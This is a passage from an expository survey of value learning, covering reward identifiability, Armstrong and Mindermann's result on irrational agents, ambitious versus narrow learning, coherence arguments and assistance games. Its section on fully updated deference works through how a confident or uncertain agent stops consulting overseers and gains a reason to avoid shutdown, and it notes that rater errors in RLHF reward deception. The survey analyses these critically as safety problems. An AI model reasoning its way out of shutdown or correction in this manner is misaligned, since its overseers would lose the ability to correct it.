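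Researchers usually assume Boltzmann rationality, meaning that people choose with some noise, taking each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. This makes behavior more informative, because a constant reward now predicts a specific pattern of random choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that, in one known environment, such behavior still determines the reward only up to shaping by a function $\Phi$. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the whole set of rewards that fit. For any choice of long-run state values, exactly one reward function matches both those values and the behavior.

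Observing choices in more environments helps because shaping depends on where actions lead. If the council moves the kiosk and the gate now opens onto a dead end, the first reward function gives no reason to use the gate, while the second still gives a reward of 1 for doing so. An observer who sees optimal behavior in every possible environment can remove this kind of ambiguity. Fewer environments may be enough in practice. The 2026 survey reports a proof that if the environments differ enough (their transition matrices must be linearly independent), a learned reward will transfer to new ones even when it is not fully identified.

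Other results from 2026 show that what can be recovered depends on how the observed person chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that if an observer knows only that a person is learning to act well and will have little regret in the long run, the person's behavior reveals only the preferred action in each state. It does not reveal how the rejected actions compare, because the person need never try them informatively. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) examines a player who responds to another player's strategy. When the responses to a fixed strategy give fewer independent equations than the reward has unknowns, the reward cannot be recovered exactly, so the paper seeks one that predicts approximately the same responses. Even this can fail if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

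### An observer who does not know how well someone chooses

All of these results assume that the observer knows how a person gets from wants to actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a pair, $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ is what the person wants. The planner $p$, which contains all of the person's skill, bias and error, turns any reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. The observer knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly. A pair is compatible with that policy if $p(R) = \pi$.

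Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Suppose a person takes tea over coffee. At least three descriptions fit:

| Description | Worth of tea | Worth of coffee | How the person chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea lover | 1 | 0 | Takes the best option | Keep tea in stock |
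| Indifferent person | 0 | 0 | Takes tea regardless | Nothing |
| Tea hater | −1 | 0 | Takes the worst option | Remove the tea |

More observations do not help, because each description can be extended to fit them. If the person also takes the train over the bus, the first description gives the train a value of 1, the second adds another fixed habit, and the third gives the train a value of −1. New environments distinguished a preference for the coffee from a preference for the gate only because the observer assumed that the person chose well in all of them.

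The first description is the sensible one for tea, but it is degenerate as an account of a whole life. If the person puts salt in the tea by mistake, the description implies that they wanted salty tea. Under this description, no action counts as an error, so an assistant that maximized this reward would only do what the person would have done anyway.

Results like this often lose their force once simpler hypotheses get more weight, as they do in AIXI. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that simplicity doesn't help here. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. For every compatible pair $(p, R)$,

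$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_1 \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2$$

The first inequality holds because a few more lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three pairs. For the tea lover, the extra code assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and chooses the action with the highest reward. The second holds because running $p$ on $R$ produces the policy. So the degenerate pairs are always within a few bits of the simplest compatible pair.

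The pair $(-p, -R)$ also gives the same policy as the correct pair, $(p, R)$, and takes only two extra minus signs to describe. Here $-p$ is the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. For example, someone who has the reverse of every preference a person has, and acts on each one as if it were its opposite, behaves exactly like that person.

The proofs of these steps hold if the programming language can express such simple operations briefly. (A contrived language could encode the correct pair as a single 0.) The last step is the conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable planner has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect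 seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner has to specify that difference correctly. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

The conjecture could be false. The shortest program for a person's policy might run the true planner on the true reward, but that would make the correct pair only about as short as the degenerate ones. It would still be at most a few bits shorter than the pair with both planner and reward negated, and no observed behavior could widen that gap.

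Another objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where someone could insert a pair of canceling minus signs into a theory and nobody would give up on Occam's razor. The comparison seems to fail because a reward function has a different purpose. Two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction, but an agent that will maximize $R$ needs to know its sign. Armstrong draws the same distinction in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, where the purpose of attributing preferences to people is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better.

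Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had reached a similar conclusion without the formalism. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was still wide open, even though it removes every practical difficulty from ambitious value learning, which seeks a utility function good enough to maximize without limit.

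A perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person. To do better, the machine has to know which parts of the person's behavior are mistakes, so the model of error is "the main affair". Accuracy can't guide the search for that model, because the full lookup table of the person's behavior is already perfectly accurate. The brain doesn't provide an obvious principled answer either. Christiano's best guess was that if someone did find out what the brain is optimizing, it would be something like reproductive success.

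### Assumptions that narrow the answer

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules out recovering values from any amount of behavior alone, but not from behavior combined with an assumption about the planner. They call such assumptions normative because no observation can establish them. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes and often agree.

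Boltzmann rationality is an assumption of this type. It requires better options to be chosen more often, which rules out the tea hater. If someone chooses tea over coffee 88 times out of 100, it implies that tea is worth $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$ units more to them. But the assumption treats errors as random, and many are systematic. Someone who buys sweets at the checkout every week and always regrets it will appear to want them. In 2015, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman responded by building particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into the model and inferring them along with the preferences.

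That works for biases the modeler has thought of. If the model is wrong, the method still returns a definite reward function, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that it may not be the person's own. Leaving something out of the model has a similar effect. If the model omits a commuter's budget, for example, someone who can't afford a taxi may appear to prefer buses.

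It might be better to learn the biases from data. This needs examples in which the reward is already known, so that the planner is the only unknown. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes this approach and describes a 2019 forerunner, in which Rohin Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner. Learning the planner could beat assuming the wrong one, but Shah's team lost more by replacing exact planning with a network's approximation than they gained by learning. An experimenter can create examples with known rewards by assigning people a goal in a game, but must then assume that they make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

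Christiano granted that simple error models are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would hold for tasks like designing a city or running a company, because the consequences are too wide-ranging.

Armstrong's own answer was a research agenda, published in 2019 as version 0.9, for synthesizing a person's preferences into a utility function. It draws on the person's mental models as well as their behavior. The first step is to find partial preferences, the comparisons people make within those models, as when someone imagines two versions of an evening and finds one worse. The second is to put these on a common scale and combine them, using the person's preferences about their own preferences to settle conflicts. The third is to estimate the result in practice from speech, behavior and other evidence. Armstrong claimed only that the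 result should be adequate, not that it would be unique.

The agenda did not become a working method. Its first step requires a way to tell what the symbols in someone's head refer to, and Armstrong left that open. By 2022 he was working on how to extend a concept to situations unlike those it was learned in. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he placed this problem at the "very center" of alignment. The problem is trivial when the question is whether a repainted car is still a car, but after an extreme change of ontology, like the diamond maker's, it can be unclear what to do.

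### False beliefs, and means mistaken for ends

Recent work has specified more exactly what an observer would need to know. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) address the problem of the hidden friend, in which a person reacts to what they believe happened. They solve it by attributing the reaction to the believed outcome rather than the real one.

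In their model, a person cares about a list of features, and $R$ gives the worth of each. A matrix $\Lambda$ records how much of each feature every possible outcome really contains, so the true values of the outcomes are $\Lambda R$. A second matrix $E$ records how much of each feature the person believes is present in each thing they are shown, so their ratings are $ER$. The designers know both matrices and the ratings, and want to find $\Lambda R$. What they cannot determine is

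$$\Lambda(\ker E \cap V)$$

Here $V$ is the set of reward functions that the designers consider possible, and $\ker E$ is the set of changes to $R$ that would leave every rating the same. The ambiguity disappears if every such change within $V$ also leaves the true value of every outcome the same. This is guaranteed if the features of any possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of the person's beliefs about the examples.

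In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates four blocks of code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The person misses a vulnerability in one block, and the other three have none. The ratings therefore contain no information about how the person values vulnerabilities, and a reward function that assigns them positive value fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the person notices removes the ambiguity, even though they still miss the first one.

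This result is encouraging because evaluators can make mistakes without ruining the inference. But the designers have to know which vulnerabilities the person misses, so the belief model functions as a normative assumption. Lang and Forré show that a less exact model can replace it if the replacement can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the exact model could and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but the paper is theoretical and does not test this.

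A different mistake arises when people judge a situation by what they expect it to lead to. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a learned reward function that confuses means with ends can lead to very bad outcomes.

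The example has three states. An agent waits in a common state worth 0, which it takes on average $1/\epsilon$ steps to leave. It then passes through an instrumental state worth −1, where it can stay indefinitely, and reaches a terminal goal worth $M$ before returning to the common state. If $\epsilon = 1/100$ and $M = 100$, an agent that keeps pursuing the goal takes an average of 102 steps per round and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it assigns 5 to the instrumental state, because good outcomes tend to follow it. Pursuing the goal then appears to earn 105 per round, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the instrumental state appears to earn 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and actually earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

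Potential-based shaping also rewards progress toward a goal, but it does no harm because it subtracts the reward when the agent leaves the state. Here the agent keeps the reward, so it can collect rewards for progress indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a standard method of learning rewards can produce this confusion. In this method, people choose between short clips of behavior, and the method assumes that they compare only the rewards within each clip. If people also consider where each clip leaves the agent, and the clips are single steps from the same starting state, even unlimited data yields a reward function equal to the long-run value of each state, plus a constant. In the three-state example, for small $\epsilon$, an agent that maximizes this reward function stays in the instrumental state whenever $M$ is at least slightly above 1.

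The theorem about severe harm covers only this small example, and the authors expect real confusions to be messier than their definition. Some evidence comes from Atari games, on which Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents with learned reward functions in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, the learned reward rose as the agent climbed, and the agent stayed on the top rung. More comparisons interpreted in the same way would not have fixed this. A model of choice that separates what people enjoy from what they anticipate might, such as the one Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024. The results would still depend on whether that model describes people correctly.

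## How much to learn, and whether uncertainty keeps the agent open to correction

Behavior cannot settle what people value, but how much this matters depends on how a machine will use what it learns. An agent that will maximize a utility function without further guidance needs one that is right in every situation, while an assistant that books meetings needs to know much less about people's values. Christiano drew this distinction in the 2015 essay *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*.

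### Ambitious and narrow learning

At the ambitious end, an AI learns someone's preferences about the very long term. It could keep pursuing its user's goals after the user died, or rebuild the kind of civilization people would want if humanity disappeared. It might spend years on subgoals the user would never have chosen, because it expected them to serve the user's real goals better. At the narrow end, the AI learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or wants to fix a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct mistakes, but only those the user would recognize as such.

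Narrow learning looks easier because it can avoid questions about population ethics and the moral status of unfamiliar creatures. Christiano questioned whether it would be enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans. Using them takes more than fixing obvious errors.

Even so, Christiano thought narrow learning would go further than it first appears, partly because some instrumental goals are very general. People want to stay in control of the AI systems they deploy, to acquire resources, and to understand the world and their own wants better. A machine could work on these goals as capably as it can without knowing what its users would eventually do with the results. But instrumental goals can stop being useful. A machine that has learned that its user wants dollars should stop collecting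 them if they become worthless, but it never learned what the dollars were for. Rohin Shah, who developed Christiano's distinction further, concedes that such a machine would not notice the change by default.

Christiano's second defense is that a machine may be unable to infer what someone wants for the distant future but still infer enough to help them think about it, for example by removing errors that frustrate their short-term aims. The machine could then define a good outcome as one the person would endorse after long deliberation of this kind. This assumes that human deliberation stays sound when its usual limits disappear. It might not if, for example, someone used new technology to make themselves permanently certain that God exists, and so cut off the reflection that would have led them to regret doing so.

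The last defense of narrow learning is bootstrapping, the idea that help with short-term goals might be all people need, because with capable assistants they might be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans themselves. Christiano concluded that effective narrow learning would make superintelligent systems much easier to control, but admitted that nobody understood the relationship very well.

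Shah organized the essay series *Value Learning* (2018–2019) around this distinction, starting with the ambitious version. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah aims only to define the behavior people want, not to compute it, and therefore allows unlimited computing power and data. The data include records of what a person would do in any simulated situation, given false memories of how they got there. A commenter objected that someone with different memories might have different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, but agreed that if the objection held, no attempt to find the true human utility function could succeed. The series then turns to the easy goal inference problem and the finding that any values fit any behavior.

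Shah defines narrow value learning differently from Christiano. *What is narrow value learning?* counts any method that produces the behavior people want in some limited domain, whether or not it represents anyone's preferences. A system that only copies its supervisor therefore qualifies, though a commenter pointed out that it would not under Christiano's definition. Shah replied that the two definitions describe the same thing, since sufficiently good copying would require learning the supervisor's instrumental goals.

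A narrow system can also outperform its supervisors by learning from their judgments, because people can often judge behavior they couldn't produce. Its domain can widen too, from choosing someone's food to advancing their life goals. If the domain widened to every possible situation, narrow value learning would differ little from ambitious value learning.

Shah ended the series doubtful about ambitious value learning and set two requirements for any alternative. A system meant to produce good long-term outcomes must keep using information about people as feedback, and its designers must state their assumptions about the mistakes in that feedback. Possible alternatives included systems that follow human norms and systems that help with particular tasks. But these are alternatives only if a very capable agent does not have to be a utility maximizer, which is the question in the middle part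 of the series.

### Whether a capable agent has to maximize a utility function

One argument that a superintelligent agent would maximize expected utility starts with how inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, and an apple for a cherry. A trader can repeat these swaps and take its money indefinitely. A superintelligent agent would presumably notice and fix any such flaw that people could find. Coherence theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, show that an agent whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. Designers could then influence only the utility function, and a slightly wrong one could be disastrous.

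Shah's objection is that acting as if one maximizes a utility function rules out nothing when the function can depend on complete histories. Take any policy $\pi$ that picks a definite action in each situation, and define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ would take} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy is certain to score 1, the maximum, so even a robot that only twitches is a perfect utility maximizer. This $U_\pi$ is also a valid utility function for Dewey's second rule, so the rule alone does not constrain how an agent will behave.

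A small error in such a function need not be dangerous either. If someone mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which a person stubs a toe, the worst result is a stubbed toe. The usual disasters come from functions that score outcomes and get something important wrong, like a function that counts diamonds and ignores people. Shah calls agents that pursue outcomes goal-directed, and argues that the theorems do not show that an intelligent agent must be goal-directed.

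*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also defends a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. The fruit trader illustrates how such a connection might work. An agent that cares about fruit at all has a reason, by its own standards, to stop trading in circles, and once it stops it will pursue fruit more effectively. The twitching robot has no such reason to change, because it has no preferences about outcomes.

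A stronger reply adds a premise about training. Developers mostly grade AI systems on results, such as whether a program passes its tests. Systems that go around in circles get bad grades, so training tends to remove that behavior and favor systems that steer toward outcomes. This seems right, and Shah has moved toward it. While writing the series, Shah did not expect deep reinforcement learning alone to produce general AI. He later thought this had a better chance, and so thought powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed. But the argument now depends on how people train AI. If the danger comes from training rather than mathematics, people could avoid it by building a different kind of system, not only by getting the goal right.

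The theorems therefore don't establish that a safe superintelligence needs an explicit utility function, let alone a weighted pool of them. Someone who wants to build an agent with an explicit utility function has to argue that it would be useful, perhaps because only an agent that plans for distant outcomes could protect people from other agents that do. Shah's argument provides no reassurance about an agent that explicitly maximizes a simple utility function, which raises all the original concerns.

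### When an uncertain agent stops asking

Dewey's agent appears to have an advantage over an agent with one fixed utility function, because it has a reason to let people correct it while it is unsure what is right. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), made this idea central to its approach to AI safety.

Suppose an act is worth +10 or −10, and the agent assigns probability $p$ to the act being good. It can act immediately, or it can first ask an overseer who knows the answer and will block the act if it is bad. Asking subtracts 0.2 from the outcome's value. Acting immediately has expected value $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$, while asking has expected value $10p - 0.2$.

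| Confidence that the act is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| 98% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.7 |

Once its confidence exceeds 98%, the agent stops asking. Reducing the penalty for asking raises this threshold, but as long as there is any penalty, a sufficiently confident agent won't ask. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the "problem of fully updated deference", an objection that MIRI raised against CHAI's approach. The agent defers to people because it expects to learn from them, so it has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can.

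The problem can start earlier, because the agent can foresee that it will learn. Suppose two utility functions are equally likely to be right. The agent would achieve a utility of 10 if it knew which one was right, but it averages 0 if it guesses. If people shut it down and do the job themselves, they achieve 6. An agent that had to choose between guessing and shutdown would accept shutdown. But if it can stay on, watch people until it knows which function is right, and then act, it expects nearly 10. So it has a reason to avoid shutdown even while it is completely unsure which function is right.

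If the right function is in the pool and the agent interprets the evidence correctly, its resistance to shutdown may not be a fault, because shutting it down would be a mistake by the users' own standards. The danger is that the right function may be missing. Its probability would then start at zero and stay there whatever the agent observed, and all the probability would be divided among wrong candidates.

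Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is unsure only about the color. This AI would have a reason to ask people which color they like. If they rejected every color, it would have to conclude that they were making mistakes, because its pool contains no utility function that rates paperclips as bad. If it became 99% confident in blue, then in the example above it would value making blue paperclips at 9.8 and asking at 9.7, so it would stop asking. The true value of making them is −10, and the overseer would have stopped the AI if consulted.

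A larger pool of utility functions would help. In principle it could contain every computable one, much as AIXI considers every program that could produce its observations. But the agent would still need a rule for interpreting the evidence, and even if it understood human behavior perfectly, it might settle on the wrong one of several functions that fit. Making some of the agent's uncertainty impossible to resolve wouldn't keep it open to correction. Once no observation can change its probabilities, the agent maximizes the average of the remaining functions, and has no more reason to defer than if that average had been its goal from the start.

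Uncertainty gives people a limited time to correct the agent, but the designers still need a learning process that arrives at the right values. Narrow learning offers a different reason for the agent to accept correction. An agent that has learned that its users want to stay in control could keep deferring to them even when it is confident about everything else. It would have to understand "control" well enough to resist finding loopholes, which Christiano listed as a requirement of the approach.

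### Learning and acting in one policy

CHAI's approach represents the relationship between person and machine as an assistance game. The person and the assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows its parameters, $\theta$. The assistant chooses its policy to maximize

$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the person's and the assistant's actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount, as before. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced this type of model in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues developed it in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

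In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah, Pedro Freire and colleagues compared this with a design in which one module learns what people want and another acts on the result. An assistant uses a single policy for both jobs. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah illustrated one advantage with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't ask yet because she is at the office. All three pies need the same crust, so an assistant makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. The two-module design can't represent this plan, because its acting module doesn't account for the chance to learn more later.

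An assistant also has a reason to ask only useful questions. A household robot whose first job is to learn the whole reward function might ask Alice what time she likes dinner, what color she would paint her house, and where she would hide if Martians invaded. All three questions bear on what she wants, but an assistant would not ask the last one unless an invasion seemed likely.

Finally, an assistant can learn from what people do while it helps them. It might begin by loading the dishwasher, notice Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, and get out the mixing bowl. Under the two-module design, the robot would have to watch her bake an entire pie before it could help with the next one.

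Dewey's third rule already has some of these advantages, because the agent judges a plan by what it will have learned by the end. But the rule leaves $P(U \mid h)$ for the designers to fill in. Assistance games improve on this by specifying where the evidence comes from. The person is part of the environment, and their behavior depends on $\theta$. Because $\theta$ is fixed before the game starts, the assistant can't rig what it learns, provided its beliefs form a proper joint distribution.

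The assistance approach is less of an answer to fully updated deference. The assistant asks a question only when the answer might change its plans, so it stops asking at the same 98% threshold as before. If every candidate for $\theta$ favors paperclips, it has no reason to ask whether to make them at all. Shah also told TalkRL that the paper describes agents that are optimal for the mathematics and sets aside how to build them.

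An assistant also needs an accurate model of how people act on what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested this with simulated people who were still learning which of several options gave the highest reward. Across 100,000 simulated runs, assistants with the correct model of the person helped most of these learners. Assistants that assumed the person already knew the best option and erred only at random could leave the person worse off than having no assistant.

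*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tries to avoid the problem by not estimating a reward function. Its assistant aims to increase, over many steps, a person's empowerment, which is roughly their ability to influence what happens. This removes the risk of maximizing a slightly wrong reward, but the assistant can't give some of the help that depends on knowing what the person is trying to do.

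### Assistance games in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to a version of the building game *Minecraft*. A person and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the person can see the plan, which is one of about $10^{400}$ possible plans. They share a reward that goes up by 1 when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and down by 1 when either does so incorrectly.

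The team first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. An agent trained with PPO could build a house when it was given the plan, but was almost no help when it wasn't. The team suspected that learning to predict the plan and to act on the prediction at the same time was too hard when the reward also depended on the other player's actions.

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the reward for each possible move, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare courses of action. The assistant is a single agent, but it works partly by separating prediction from action. Unlike the two-module design, its search can account for what the person will do next.

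Laidlaw and colleagues compared the assistants over 1,000 games with houses that had not appeared in training. A model that imitated human players filled the person's role.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
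| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With AssistanceZero, the simulated person completed more of the house and took 21% fewer actions than when working alone. In a separate study, real players needed significantly fewer actions with its help. They rated it considerably more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by imitation and nearly as helpful as an expert human.

The assistant also learned from corrections. In one game it built the walls a block too high, and when the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Uncertainty about the goal is supposed to produce this kind of response. But the reward in these games always measures progress toward some arrangement of blocks, and the assistant is designed with this built in. The experiments show that an assistant can cope with an enormous set of possible goals, but they don't test what it does when the person wants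 something outside that set or wants to turn it off.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) supplies some of the missing theory. It gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. It measures success by "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair achieves and what it would have achieved with the best joint policies in hindsight. In its model, the person sees the relevant facts about the world, while the assistant sees only what the person does.

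### How laboratories convey values to models

The leading laboratories have not adopted this approach for their general-purpose models. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, developers usually train a network on a large body of data, then train it to imitate examples of good answers, and finally reward it for answers that human raters prefer. This last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, involves learning a reward function from people's judgments, but it doesn't give the finished model a pool of utility functions to update as it works.

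By Shah's definition, this is narrow value learning over a very wide domain. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it has two weaknesses that assistance games would avoid. Raters can mistake an unhelpful answer for a good one, which rewards deception. Raters also judge single answers, so the model has little incentive to ask what the user meant. They propose using assistance games for this final stage of training, but all their experiments are in *Minecraft*.

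AI laboratories also convey values in writing. Anthropic, for example, has a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should act and why. The model must interpret the values in such a document, which does not list candidate utility functions or give a rule for updating their probabilities.
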